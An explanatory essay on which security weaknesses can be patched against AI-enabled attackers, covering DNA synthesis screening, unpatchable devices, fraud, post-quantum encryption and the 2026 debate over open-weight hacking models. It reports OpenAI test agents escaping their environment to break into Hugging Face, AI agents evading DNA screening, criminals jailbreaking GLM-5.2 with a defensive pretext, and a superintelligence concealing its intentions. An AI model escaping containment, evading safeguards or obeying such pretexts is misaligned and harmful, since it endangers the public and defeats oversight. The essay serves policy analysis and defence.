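Earlier detection gives every other defence more time. If health officials notice an outbreak when one person in 10,000 has caught the disease, instead of one in 1,000, they gain about 17 days if cases double every five days (log₂ 10, or 3.3 doublings). One way to detect outbreaks earlier is to sequence all the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travellers, which can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

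The United States is not well prepared to do this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the country's system as "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats". According to Transformer, the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the Department of Health and Human Services' staff in 2025 and sharply reduced the capacity of the agencies that track disease and approve vaccines. This defence therefore became slower in the country with the most advanced AI models, even as those models became more capable.

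Masks and air filters work even when no one has identified the pathogen. An N95 respirator stops at least 95 percent of the particles in its certification test, and it works the same way whichever pathogen the particles carry. People can put such measures in place before an attack, and the measures protect against many pathogens at once, much as Mozilla rules out a whole class of software flaws instead of fixing each one.

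They also work well in combination. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, defences have to bring that number below one for the outbreak to shrink. Better ventilation and filters that prevent 40 percent of infections would lower it to 1.8, and respirators that prevent half would lower it to 1.5. Neither is enough alone, but together they would lower it to 0.9. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic risk, calls this layering of imperfect defences the Swiss cheese model.

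The difficulty is getting these protections adopted. Respirators help only if somebody has stockpiled them and people wear them properly, and each building's owner has to pay for cleaner air. ASHRAE, the American society that writes ventilation standards, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in 2023, but it is binding only where a regulator or building owner adopts it. Cleaner air also doesn't protect against a pathogen that spreads through food or attacks crops.

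### Screening orders for DNA

Someone without a sample of a pathogen may try to build the pathogen from synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialised companies. These companies can screen orders by comparing each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Screening is the part of biological defence most like patching software, because when a supplier improves its screening, the improvement applies to all its customers at once.

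Even so, adoption of screening has taken decades. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups had written screening software by the mid-2000s, but companies could choose whether to use it. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

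The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, summarizes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software with simulated attacks. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in a laboratory. New synthesizers must block any job that an approved screener has not authorised. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

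But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other objections from specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but criticises the exemption for sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy stops at the US border and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these machines back. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work in time.

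Some of these gaps may close. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the rules beyond federal grantees. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) says foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

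Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax. If 80 percent of suppliers screen and nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order, a supplier picked at random has a 72 percent chance of catching it. An attacker who tries four suppliers would then have a 73 percent chance of getting the order past at least one (1 − 0.72⁴), but each attempt would also have a 72 percent chance of raising an alarm. Screening at that level is therefore a weak barrier if companies only refuse dangerous orders, and a much stronger one if they report them quickly and the police act.

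AI is also making screening harder. Transformer reported that when Anthropic tested its models in early 2026, none could reliably design DNA fragments that both passed screening and fitted together. By September, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reported that AI agents did better than the median human expert at designing fragments and at evading screening. Monrad and colleagues say that many current screening methods may need patches to cope with AI agents, and that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces. They are optimistic about the fixes but accept that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped.

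Google DeepMind has tried another approach, a watermark for AI-designed proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept. A supplier could use the watermark to recognise designs from a participating tool, but anyone running their own copy of an open design tool could presumably leave the watermark out.

### Do AI models help beginners in a laboratory?

How much protection these defences must provide depends on whether a model can replace laboratory experience. The best controlled evidence is still Active Site's 2025 trial, in which AI made no significant difference to beginners' performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants worked alone for eight weeks, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They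 had an equipped laboratory and a long list of materials, some irrelevant, but no instructions. The AI models ran without their outer safety filters.

Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it finished the core tasks, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter to AI raising it 2.6-fold. There were signs of a modest benefit on parts of the work. On 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, and people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, though the interval (0.74 to 2.62) includes no benefit.

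For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND went through the participants' notebooks and conversations. They found that some had failed because they used the wrong materials or method, whereas many readers had taken the result as proof that hands-on skill was the obstacle. One task was to join pieces of DNA into a ring. Participants first had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 by reading sequences, which needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, and bad advice from the models was often the reason the others did not.

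The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41 percent, instead of 12 in 56, or 21 percent. If better advice had brought all 60 people who started the task to that point, and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions, and they expect a new trial to find a larger effect.

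AI already helps novices a lot with work that needs only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices were still not getting all the help available. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

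These results are compatible if models first remove planning errors and leave the manual ones. Open-weight models have since outperformed the 2025 models on general tests, so the trial's reassuring result may not hold for the models people can download now.

### Skill, materials and motive

People who doubt the danger usually point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists gain by practice and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty, and that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic ones. A beginner can learn basic skills, such as handling liquids or keeping equipment sterile, in days with a supervisor and in weeks without one. Learning to run a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual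 describes takes years.

The trial supports part of this. More than half of the participants with only the internet learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but only 7 percent completed the whole sequence. As with long hacking attacks, the individual steps were within reach, but completing all of them was much harder. Still, five beginners finished without any AI, so lack of experience is not an absolute barrier. A real attacker would find it harder, because the participants had a ready-made laboratory and didn't have to hide.

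A lack of skill can't be the only reason attacks have been rare. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, while the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit on long-term risks, says the first question about terrorism should be "why there is so little of it". He answers that few people want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise.

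This is reassuring only while few people have both the motive and the skill. If one in 1,000 people with the motive has the skill, and a released model raises that to one in 100, the number of capable attackers grows tenfold even if the number of people with the motive stays the same. Getting materials would then be the main remaining obstacle, so the gaps in DNA screening matter more as models improve.

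The opposing view is that attackers already have the advantage. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises a RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues that makes this comparison. A pathogen spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. Building a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while stockpiles and response systems cost billions. Defenders must prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens, any one of which could be enough for an attacker. Attackers can also keep trying after repeated failures. Defenders lead only in money, equipment and access to knowledge, and that lead may shrink.

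The point about failure seems the weakest, because an attacker's mistake can infect the attacker and every suspicious order gives the police a chance to intervene. The other asymmetries are hard to dispute for a contagious pathogen, and none depends on which AI model is newest. But nobody has yet shown that a model can guide a beginner through every step of such an attack.

### Devices that get no updates

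Software inside machines is often much harder to fix than software on a laptop. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers. Installing it took around three minutes, but each patient had to visit a clinic. Two years later the FDA warned that attackers could take over some older Medtronic insulin pumps. The company could not update them adequately, so patients had to switch to a different model.

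Controllers in factories and waterworks are also hard to patch. They may run for 15 or 20 years, sometimes after the manufacturer has closed, and the operator can install an update only when the plant stops. Until then, operators usually protect a controller by keeping it off the internet and filtering traffic between it and the rest of the network. They can set this up in weeks, but it fails if an intruder gets inside the network or a technician opens a connection for maintenance.

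Since 2023, US law has required makers of new networked medical devices to plan for security fixes. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require updates for most new digital products from December 2027. Neither law helps with devices already in use. If devices last 15 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, two thirds of the old ones will still be running five years after a new rule takes effect, and a third after ten.

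A model that can find flaws in old device software can be used against these devices for this whole period. Keeping the source code secret gives limited protection, since Claude Mythos Preview built attacks on Windows from compiled programs alone. An attacker can also buy the same device second-hand and practise on it without setting off an alarm.

### Fraud and impersonation

In January 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like senior colleagues. The fraudsters exploited the ordinary assumption that a familiar face on a screen belongs to a colleague, not a software failure.

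Companies can fix much of this quickly by requiring employees to confirm any request for money made by call or message, using a phone number already on file, before they send it. The rule costs little and keeps working when fake voices improve, because employees do not have to recognise the fake. Detection software is a less durable defence because, like OpenAI's detector for GPT-2, it has to keep up with whatever generates the fakes.

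Households are harder to protect. A family can agree on a code word for emergencies, but millions of families would each have to do so and remember it under pressure. Banks can protect more people at once by delaying unusual payments. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most victims of fraudulent transfers up to £85,000, which gives banks a reason to stop these transfers. Delays don't protect victims who pay in cryptocurrency or gift cards. An old voice model therefore remains almost as effective against a frightened grandparent as it was at release, even after careful finance departments have learned to stop most of the fraud it enables.

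### Abusive imagery

Abusive imagery doesn't exploit a weakness in any system, so defenders have nothing to patch. They can only limit its spread and punish the people responsible. Under the Take It Down Act, a US law whose removal rules took effect in May 2026, platforms must delete intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms can also store a digital fingerprint of a known image and block further uploads of it. But a new image has no stored fingerprint, and a model can produce new images faster than analysts can catalogue them. Neither measure reaches images that offenders keep on their own machines or share in private groups, and victims have usually been harmed before they make their first request.

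### Encrypted data that somebody has already copied

Spies can record encrypted messages today and store them until somebody finds a way to read them. The messages' owner can re-encrypt its own archive and protect new messages with a better method, but it cannot change the spies' copies. Like released weights, those copies are irreversible in form.

Until recently the main worry was a future quantum computer, which could break the methods that most of the internet uses to agree on secret keys. In 2024 NIST published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such a machine. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, then announced that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish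 the methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected, but both moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The findings do not break RSA-2048, which is widely used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomingbit.

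How much old data is at risk depends on details that the companies have withheld. If the weakness affects digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, attackers could forge signatures until people switch but could not read recorded conversations. If it affects the exchange of secret keys, recorded conversations may become readable, and switching will protect only later ones.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca offers a simple test for the second case. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to switch, and *z* the years until an adversary can break the old method. There is a problem if

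*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for 30 years, needs three years to switch encryption, and has current encryption that will last another ten. Anything a spy records during those three years will become readable with at least 20 years of secrecy left to run. Switching in one year would limit the spy to one year of records, but even a fast switch can't protect data recorded before it. Those recordings become harmless only as their secrets lose value, which may take a day for a one-time password and a lifetime for a diagnosis.

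AI shortens *z*, and an open-weight release could shorten it for people who have no quantum computer and no research staff. No open-weight model is known to have found these weaknesses, and open-weight models have trailed by more than half a year in advanced mathematics. But others can learn from the announcement that there is something to find, much as a vague hint about a software flaw can be enough for a capable model to find it.

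The replacement is not certain to be secure either. On November 30, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain problems in lattice mathematics, the field that the main post-quantum standards are based on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break those standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but it advised people to continue the switch. Many browsers already combine an old method with a new one, so a spy would have to break both. Browser makers and large websites can make such changes within months, but banks, satellites and factory equipment may need a decade.

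### A matter of degree

Most of these weaknesses are unpatchable only at present levels of effort. A country that has stored respirators and rehearsed vaccine production is less exposed to the same pathogen than one that has dismissed its disease-tracking staff. Some of the missing work would be cheap to fund. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing benchtop DNA synthesizers. The table is ordered roughly from the fastest and most complete defence to the least complete, and includes browser flaws for comparison. Several of the times are rough judgements.

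| Weakness | Main defence | Who has to act | Time needed | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws | Automatic update | Developer, then users who restart | Days to weeks | Flaws nobody has found |
| Fake calls to companies | Confirmation through a known number | Each company | Days to months | Households, careless firms |
| Encryption of new data | Post-quantum methods | Software makers and network operators | Months to a decade | Systems that switch late |
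| Orders for synthetic DNA | Screening and reporting | Suppliers and governments | October 2027 for US federal grantees, no date for others | Private buyers, other countries, old benchtop machines |
| Devices without updates | Isolation, then replacement | Each operator or patient | Weeks to isolate, 10 to 20 years to replace | Old devices still in use |
| Contagious pathogens | Vaccines, respirators, clean air | Whole populations | About a year for the fastest new vaccine, longer for buildings | People not yet protected, diseases without a vaccine |
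| Abusive imagery | Removal after a report | Platforms | 48 hours under US law | Private copies, harm already done |
| Encrypted data already copied | None | Nobody can | Never | Every secret that still matters when the encryption fails |

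## What happened when open models approached the hacking ability of Claude Mythos?

Defenders have a better chance against hacking models than against other dangerous models because people can repair software. That advantage was tested in 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. On August 25, 140 days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was about as good at building attacks. By early December, criminals had been able to download it for more than three months. There had been a rush of serious software flaws and some large attacks, but no general breakdown, although some people had predicted a disaster if criminals got such a model. Investigators had tied little of the damage to open-weight models.

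### The head start

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, explains the worry that the model could put high-end hacking within reach of many more governments and criminal groups. Historically, attackers exploited only 5 or 6 percent of discovered flaws, because turning a flaw into a working attack took experts a lot of time and money. Mythos Preview could do that work alone, perhaps within minutes or hours of finding a flaw.

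Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders the model first. It committed $100 million in free credits and $4 million in donations, according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*. In Anthropic's later study of known flaws, each working Windows exploit cost about $2,000. At that price, $100 million would cover about 50,000 exploits, so the defenders were more likely to run short of engineers than credits.

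OpenAI responded in April by offering other defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that it had trained to accept more security work, as Willison noted at the time. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls Anthropic's restrictive approach excessive and probably bad for security in the long run.

The partners found more than 10,000 flaws, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Firefox has the clearest record of repairs. Its developers fixed 423 security flaws in April, about 17 months' worth at the previous year's rate. One of the flaws Mozilla describes was in the code that lays out tables on a web page. A tiny test page used an odd setting to add more than 65,535 rows, the largest number that part of the code could store, and the count overflowed. Mozilla had for years run automated tests that feed the browser random input,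 but they hadn't caught the flaw.

Several of the other flaws the model found were ways to escape Firefox's sandbox. To look for these, Mozilla let the model rewrite the code inside the sandbox, as if an attacker had already taken over that part of the browser, and asked it to break out. Random testing is notoriously bad at finding such flaws.

The harm avoided is hard to estimate from these counts. At the historical rate, attackers would have exploited only 500 or 600 of the 10,000 flaws Glasswing found, so the total overstates what the project prevented. But that rate was low partly because exploits were expensive to write, and it would probably have risen once a model could write them cheaply.

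### How close GLM-5.3 came

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while selected security partners could test it in controlled environments. The company had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It had not expected the model to get so much better at exploiting them. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the model picked up this second skill by learning to earn more reward in training.

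Z.ai published scores on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, and ExploitBench, which tests turning them into attacks.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% |

GLM-5.3 scored highest on CyberGym, but the top three models were within a point of each other, too close to rank. On ExploitBench it was nearly 24 points behind Mythos 5, which is a later model than Mythos Preview, the one Anthropic restricted in April. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57 percent on ExploitBench, so GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with it, but closed models had improved in the meantime.

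Anthropic's own tests produced similar results. GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to the Donweb blog article *GLM-5.3*. The difference of six could easily be due to chance.

Z.ai also ran a smaller effort similar to Glasswing. It reported that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, and it offered to scan open-source projects at their maintainers' request. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of the flaws were medium to high in severity, whereas Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. Either way, other people had many flaws to fix, and most of the maintainers had at best a couple of weeks before the weights came out.

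### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4. It kept to that date, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that the weights were on Hugging Face.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports how the models did on the company's in-house test of exploiting real flaws. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material included solved 90.5 percent, and the released version solved 81 percent. Removing the material therefore took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

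Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent, so the released Kimi stayed just below a model that people could already get. Moonshot was in effect limiting its marginal risk relative to other open-weight models. That is a stricter standard than comparing a release with the best closed model, and few developers have applied one when it made their own product less capable. But attackers still have everything they had before, and someone with the weights and suitable training data could also try to train the missing skill back in.

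### What people had predicted

Predictions of harm from a model like Mythos varied a lot in strength. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several from April. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to get "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits for essentially all the software on Earth", and chaos to follow. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's developers have a fix.

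When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models that could hack nearly as well as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

Nobody in this group gave a date or an amount of damage, so it is hard to say whether they were right. Faster attacks would be enough to make Brockman's warning come true, while Wiblin's requires a disaster and also depends on when criminals get the model. A model matching Mythos Preview in August, after defenders had been repairing software since April, is a milder case than the one Wiblin was asked to imagine.

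### October 2026

The most serious disclosures came in October. On the 21st, the PHP Group, which maintains a programming language that runs much of the web, released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run commands on someone else's server. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives them a severity of 9.2 out of 10.

Two security teams had found the flaws, both with closed models. According to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol in an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, and Wiz, a company within Google Cloud, used Gemini 4 Argon. An audit had already found one of the two flaws in 2024, but the PHP developers set it aside because they had bigger worries, couldn't agree on a fix, and knew of no practical way to exploit it. Flaws of this kind used to make up the 95 percent that went unexploited, but by 2026 a model could find a practical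 way to exploit this one.

The fixes were due on October 22, but the PHP Group moved the release up a day after somebody who apparently didn't know the flaws were secret mentioned them on a public forum. The PHP Foundation also blamed Calif for leaking a video of the attack, and the company Chainguard for publishing fixes six hours early. Attackers were using the flaws before the official fix came out.

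Attackers used the flaws, and Dowling (2026), in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*, says the attack works on current versions of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three of the most common systems for running websites. Some programmers thought the alarm was overblown, because AI models often produce exploits that depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as a server that will already run any file an attacker uploads. That seems too dismissive here, given the actual attacks. But much of the visible disruption came from administrators protecting themselves. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the fixes.

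GitLab, which companies run on their own servers to store and manage code, had three critical flaws in three months. The first let attackers change or delete public projects without logging in, and they exploited it soon after its disclosure in August (Arghire, 2026, *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*). The second let them read any file on the server, and they exploited it in September, one day after its disclosure (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*).

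The third flaw, in October, had the maximum severity score of 10 and had been in GitLab since 2014 (The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026)). An attacker soon tried to exploit it on the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a free operating system. The project's staff rebuilt the server and found that upgrading GitLab had not been enough, because part of the weakness was in their copy of Ruby, the language GitLab is written in (The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026)). Other organisations that only upgraded GitLab could therefore still have been exposed.

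Silcock lists half a dozen other problems from about the same week, including a set of Linux flaws that somebody posted in the wrong group chat. People started calling the month Black October.

Open-weight models probably contributed little to this. Most of what happened in October could have happened even if Z.ai had never published anything. Security companies found the PHP flaws with closed models, and attackers learned about them from leaks. Attackers were also exploiting the first GitLab flaw by August 20, five days before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so they could already move quickly without it.

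An open-weight model could still have helped with the last step, turning a published fix into a working attack. Epoch AI's Firefox experiments showed that GLM-5.3 can do this for about $1,000 each time. Silcock advises assuming that somebody has a full exploit as soon as a developer announces a fix. An attack developed with GLM-5.3 would look the same as any other on the victim's server.

### Attacks with open-weight models

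There is direct evidence that attackers have used open-weight models, but not that this has caused a disaster. In the biggest known case, the August attack on print-management software, one operator's agents broke into 395 organisations with the help of a cheap open-weight model.

According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found earlier in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This doesn't prove that the attacker used an open model, because open-source agent software can run on a closed one.

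Criminals showed interest in GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release in June, when hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around its refusals. Telling it "I want to protect my company from brute-force attacks" was sometimes enough. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* also quotes Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon, who points out that criminals had been paying one another for malicious chatbots and stolen access to closed models, and could now build their own.

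But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that many of the AI-written exploits and malware researchers had found were not very good. Baker, who was talking about a less capable model, thought that criminals wanted to use AI on a large scale but mostly lacked the skill. If lack of skill held them back, a quiet autumn may mean that criminals are still learning, and the danger from GLM-5.3 could grow for a while after its release before it fades.

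### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident that both sides of the debate cite most often started at OpenAI, a closed laboratory. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in building attacks. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. After commercial models refused to help analyse the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff did so with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

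So an open-weight model helped clean up damage done by a closed model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated. According to The Next Web, he argues that attackers move faster than defenders because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

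The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse them and that keeps their data in-house, but poor evidence that such a model has to be open to everyone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber was meant for this kind of work, and a response team with approved access to something similar might not have needed GLM-5.2. But an approval scheme helps only those who sign up before an emergency, and Hugging Face, a large and well-connected company, didn't have one that worked when it needed it.

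The break-in also makes it harder to tally the harm from open and closed models. Keeping the weights private did not prevent it, because the attack came from the developer's own test.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been fine?

After seeing the first weeks following GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, concluded in an October 6 post that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He thought such a release would have led to more hacking and been bad for society, but expected it to speed up existing trends rather than cause a sudden jump in risk.

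The argument is that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people afraid of Mythos, but more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. The people who warned about open weights had in effect made a testable prediction, and it looked as if they were going to be wrong.

Lambert had been less confident in the spring. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he conceded that Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares, because vulnerable computer systems are a more tangible problem than the hypothetical biological risks people had associated with GPT-4.

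PHP2Shell and the October GitLab flaw followed, along with steady criticism. Some critics said that nobody in the field had predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered on October 30 by quoting Wiblin and the others, and added that what matters is how the public and the federal government understand a warning, whatever its exact wording. His reply is fair in Wiblin's case but less fair to Anthropic, which had written only that the fallout could be severe.

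Lambert stood by most of his claim but said he was nervous about it and is not a security expert. He conceded that he should have defined "fine", and that it might be the wrong word for what he now expects, which is a costly period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described Mythos as the start of an unstable era. He wrote that the chaos had so far been limited to those who run large digital products, but that this could change. While he was writing, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions. He gave this little weight, since such thefts were common long before AI.

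Both sides expect extra harm from open models, though neither view implies that public infrastructure is about to collapse. Lambert expects more break-ins and expensive repairs. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic a week before Lambert's first post, judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but accepted that defenders benefit too. The two sides disagree about whether the extra harm is a reason to withhold a model. Papadatos thinks it is, and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

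Scott Alexander's view is closer to Lambert's, but for a different reason. On Astral Codex Ten, he accepts that criminals with open-weight models may do billions of dollars of damage. But he argues that people would see the damage mounting and could respond, whereas a hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready. He therefore thinks it is reasonable to wait and see with hacking but not with an AI takeover.

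### Why August is a poor guide to April

Even if GLM-5.3 turns out to have done little harm, an open-weight Mythos might have done more in April. By August, defenders had been repairing software for four and a half months. Criminals using Mythos on Firefox in April would have had hundreds more flaws to find than in August.

Defenders also had better tools by August. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both far better than GLM-5.3 at building attacks, so a company with access to either could check its software with a stronger model than the attacker's. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day with the same model, and the need to test repairs before using them would have slowed the defenders.

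Lambert could fairly reply that the head start reached only part of the world's software. PHP and GitLab still had critical flaws in October that were years old, and many smaller programs had probably never been scanned. If a model like Mythos could cause chaos wherever nobody had prepared, GLM-5.3 should have caused some. No chaos followed, which suggests that something besides Glasswing was holding attackers back. The other steps of a real attack, the cost of the hardware or the shortage of skill that Baker describes could each explain it, and all of them would have applied in April too.

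This makes the strongest predictions look less likely, but it can't settle the matter, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 without the early access. The public record would look much the same whether the early access prevented a disaster or made a modest difference to a problem that would never have become a disaster.

### How much a quiet few months can prove

Too little time has also passed for the lack of a disaster to be much evidence against predictions of a rare catastrophe. Suppose that releasing a model like GLM-5.3 leads to one disaster a week on average, at random times. The chance of seeing none in the 42 days between its release and Lambert's first post is exp(−6), or about 1 in 400, so the quiet start is strong evidence against predictions of immediate chaos. But if the average is one disaster a year, the chance of a quiet 42 days is exp(−42/365), or 89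 percent, and even by December 5, after 102 days, it is still 76 percent.

The evidence is also skewed because public reports will tend to overstate the share of attacks that involve closed models. OpenAI can spot and report a criminal who uses ChatGPT, but no company has logs of GLM-5.3 running on a private machine, and victims can't see which model was used. The lack of serious attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a model that somebody monitors.

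Some of this could be measured without identifying the model used in each attack. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that governments track how many previously unknown flaws are found after each model release, how severe they are, whether the number is rising, whether software makers are fixing them, and what people can find with older and open-weight models. Another possible measure is the time between a fix and the first attack, compared before and after each open-weight release. That time was already very short for GitLab in August, before GLM-5.3's weights were released, so a change would be easier to see in less prominent software, where attackers used to take weeks or not attack at all.

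## Can a delay before release give defenders enough time?

A delay before release gives defenders enough time if they finish protecting themselves before attackers get the same capability some other way. A browser maker with many engineers may manage this in a few months. A water company with 20-year-old controllers probably can't, so a delay long enough to fix one weakness may be too short for another.

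### When the adaptation buffer opens and closes

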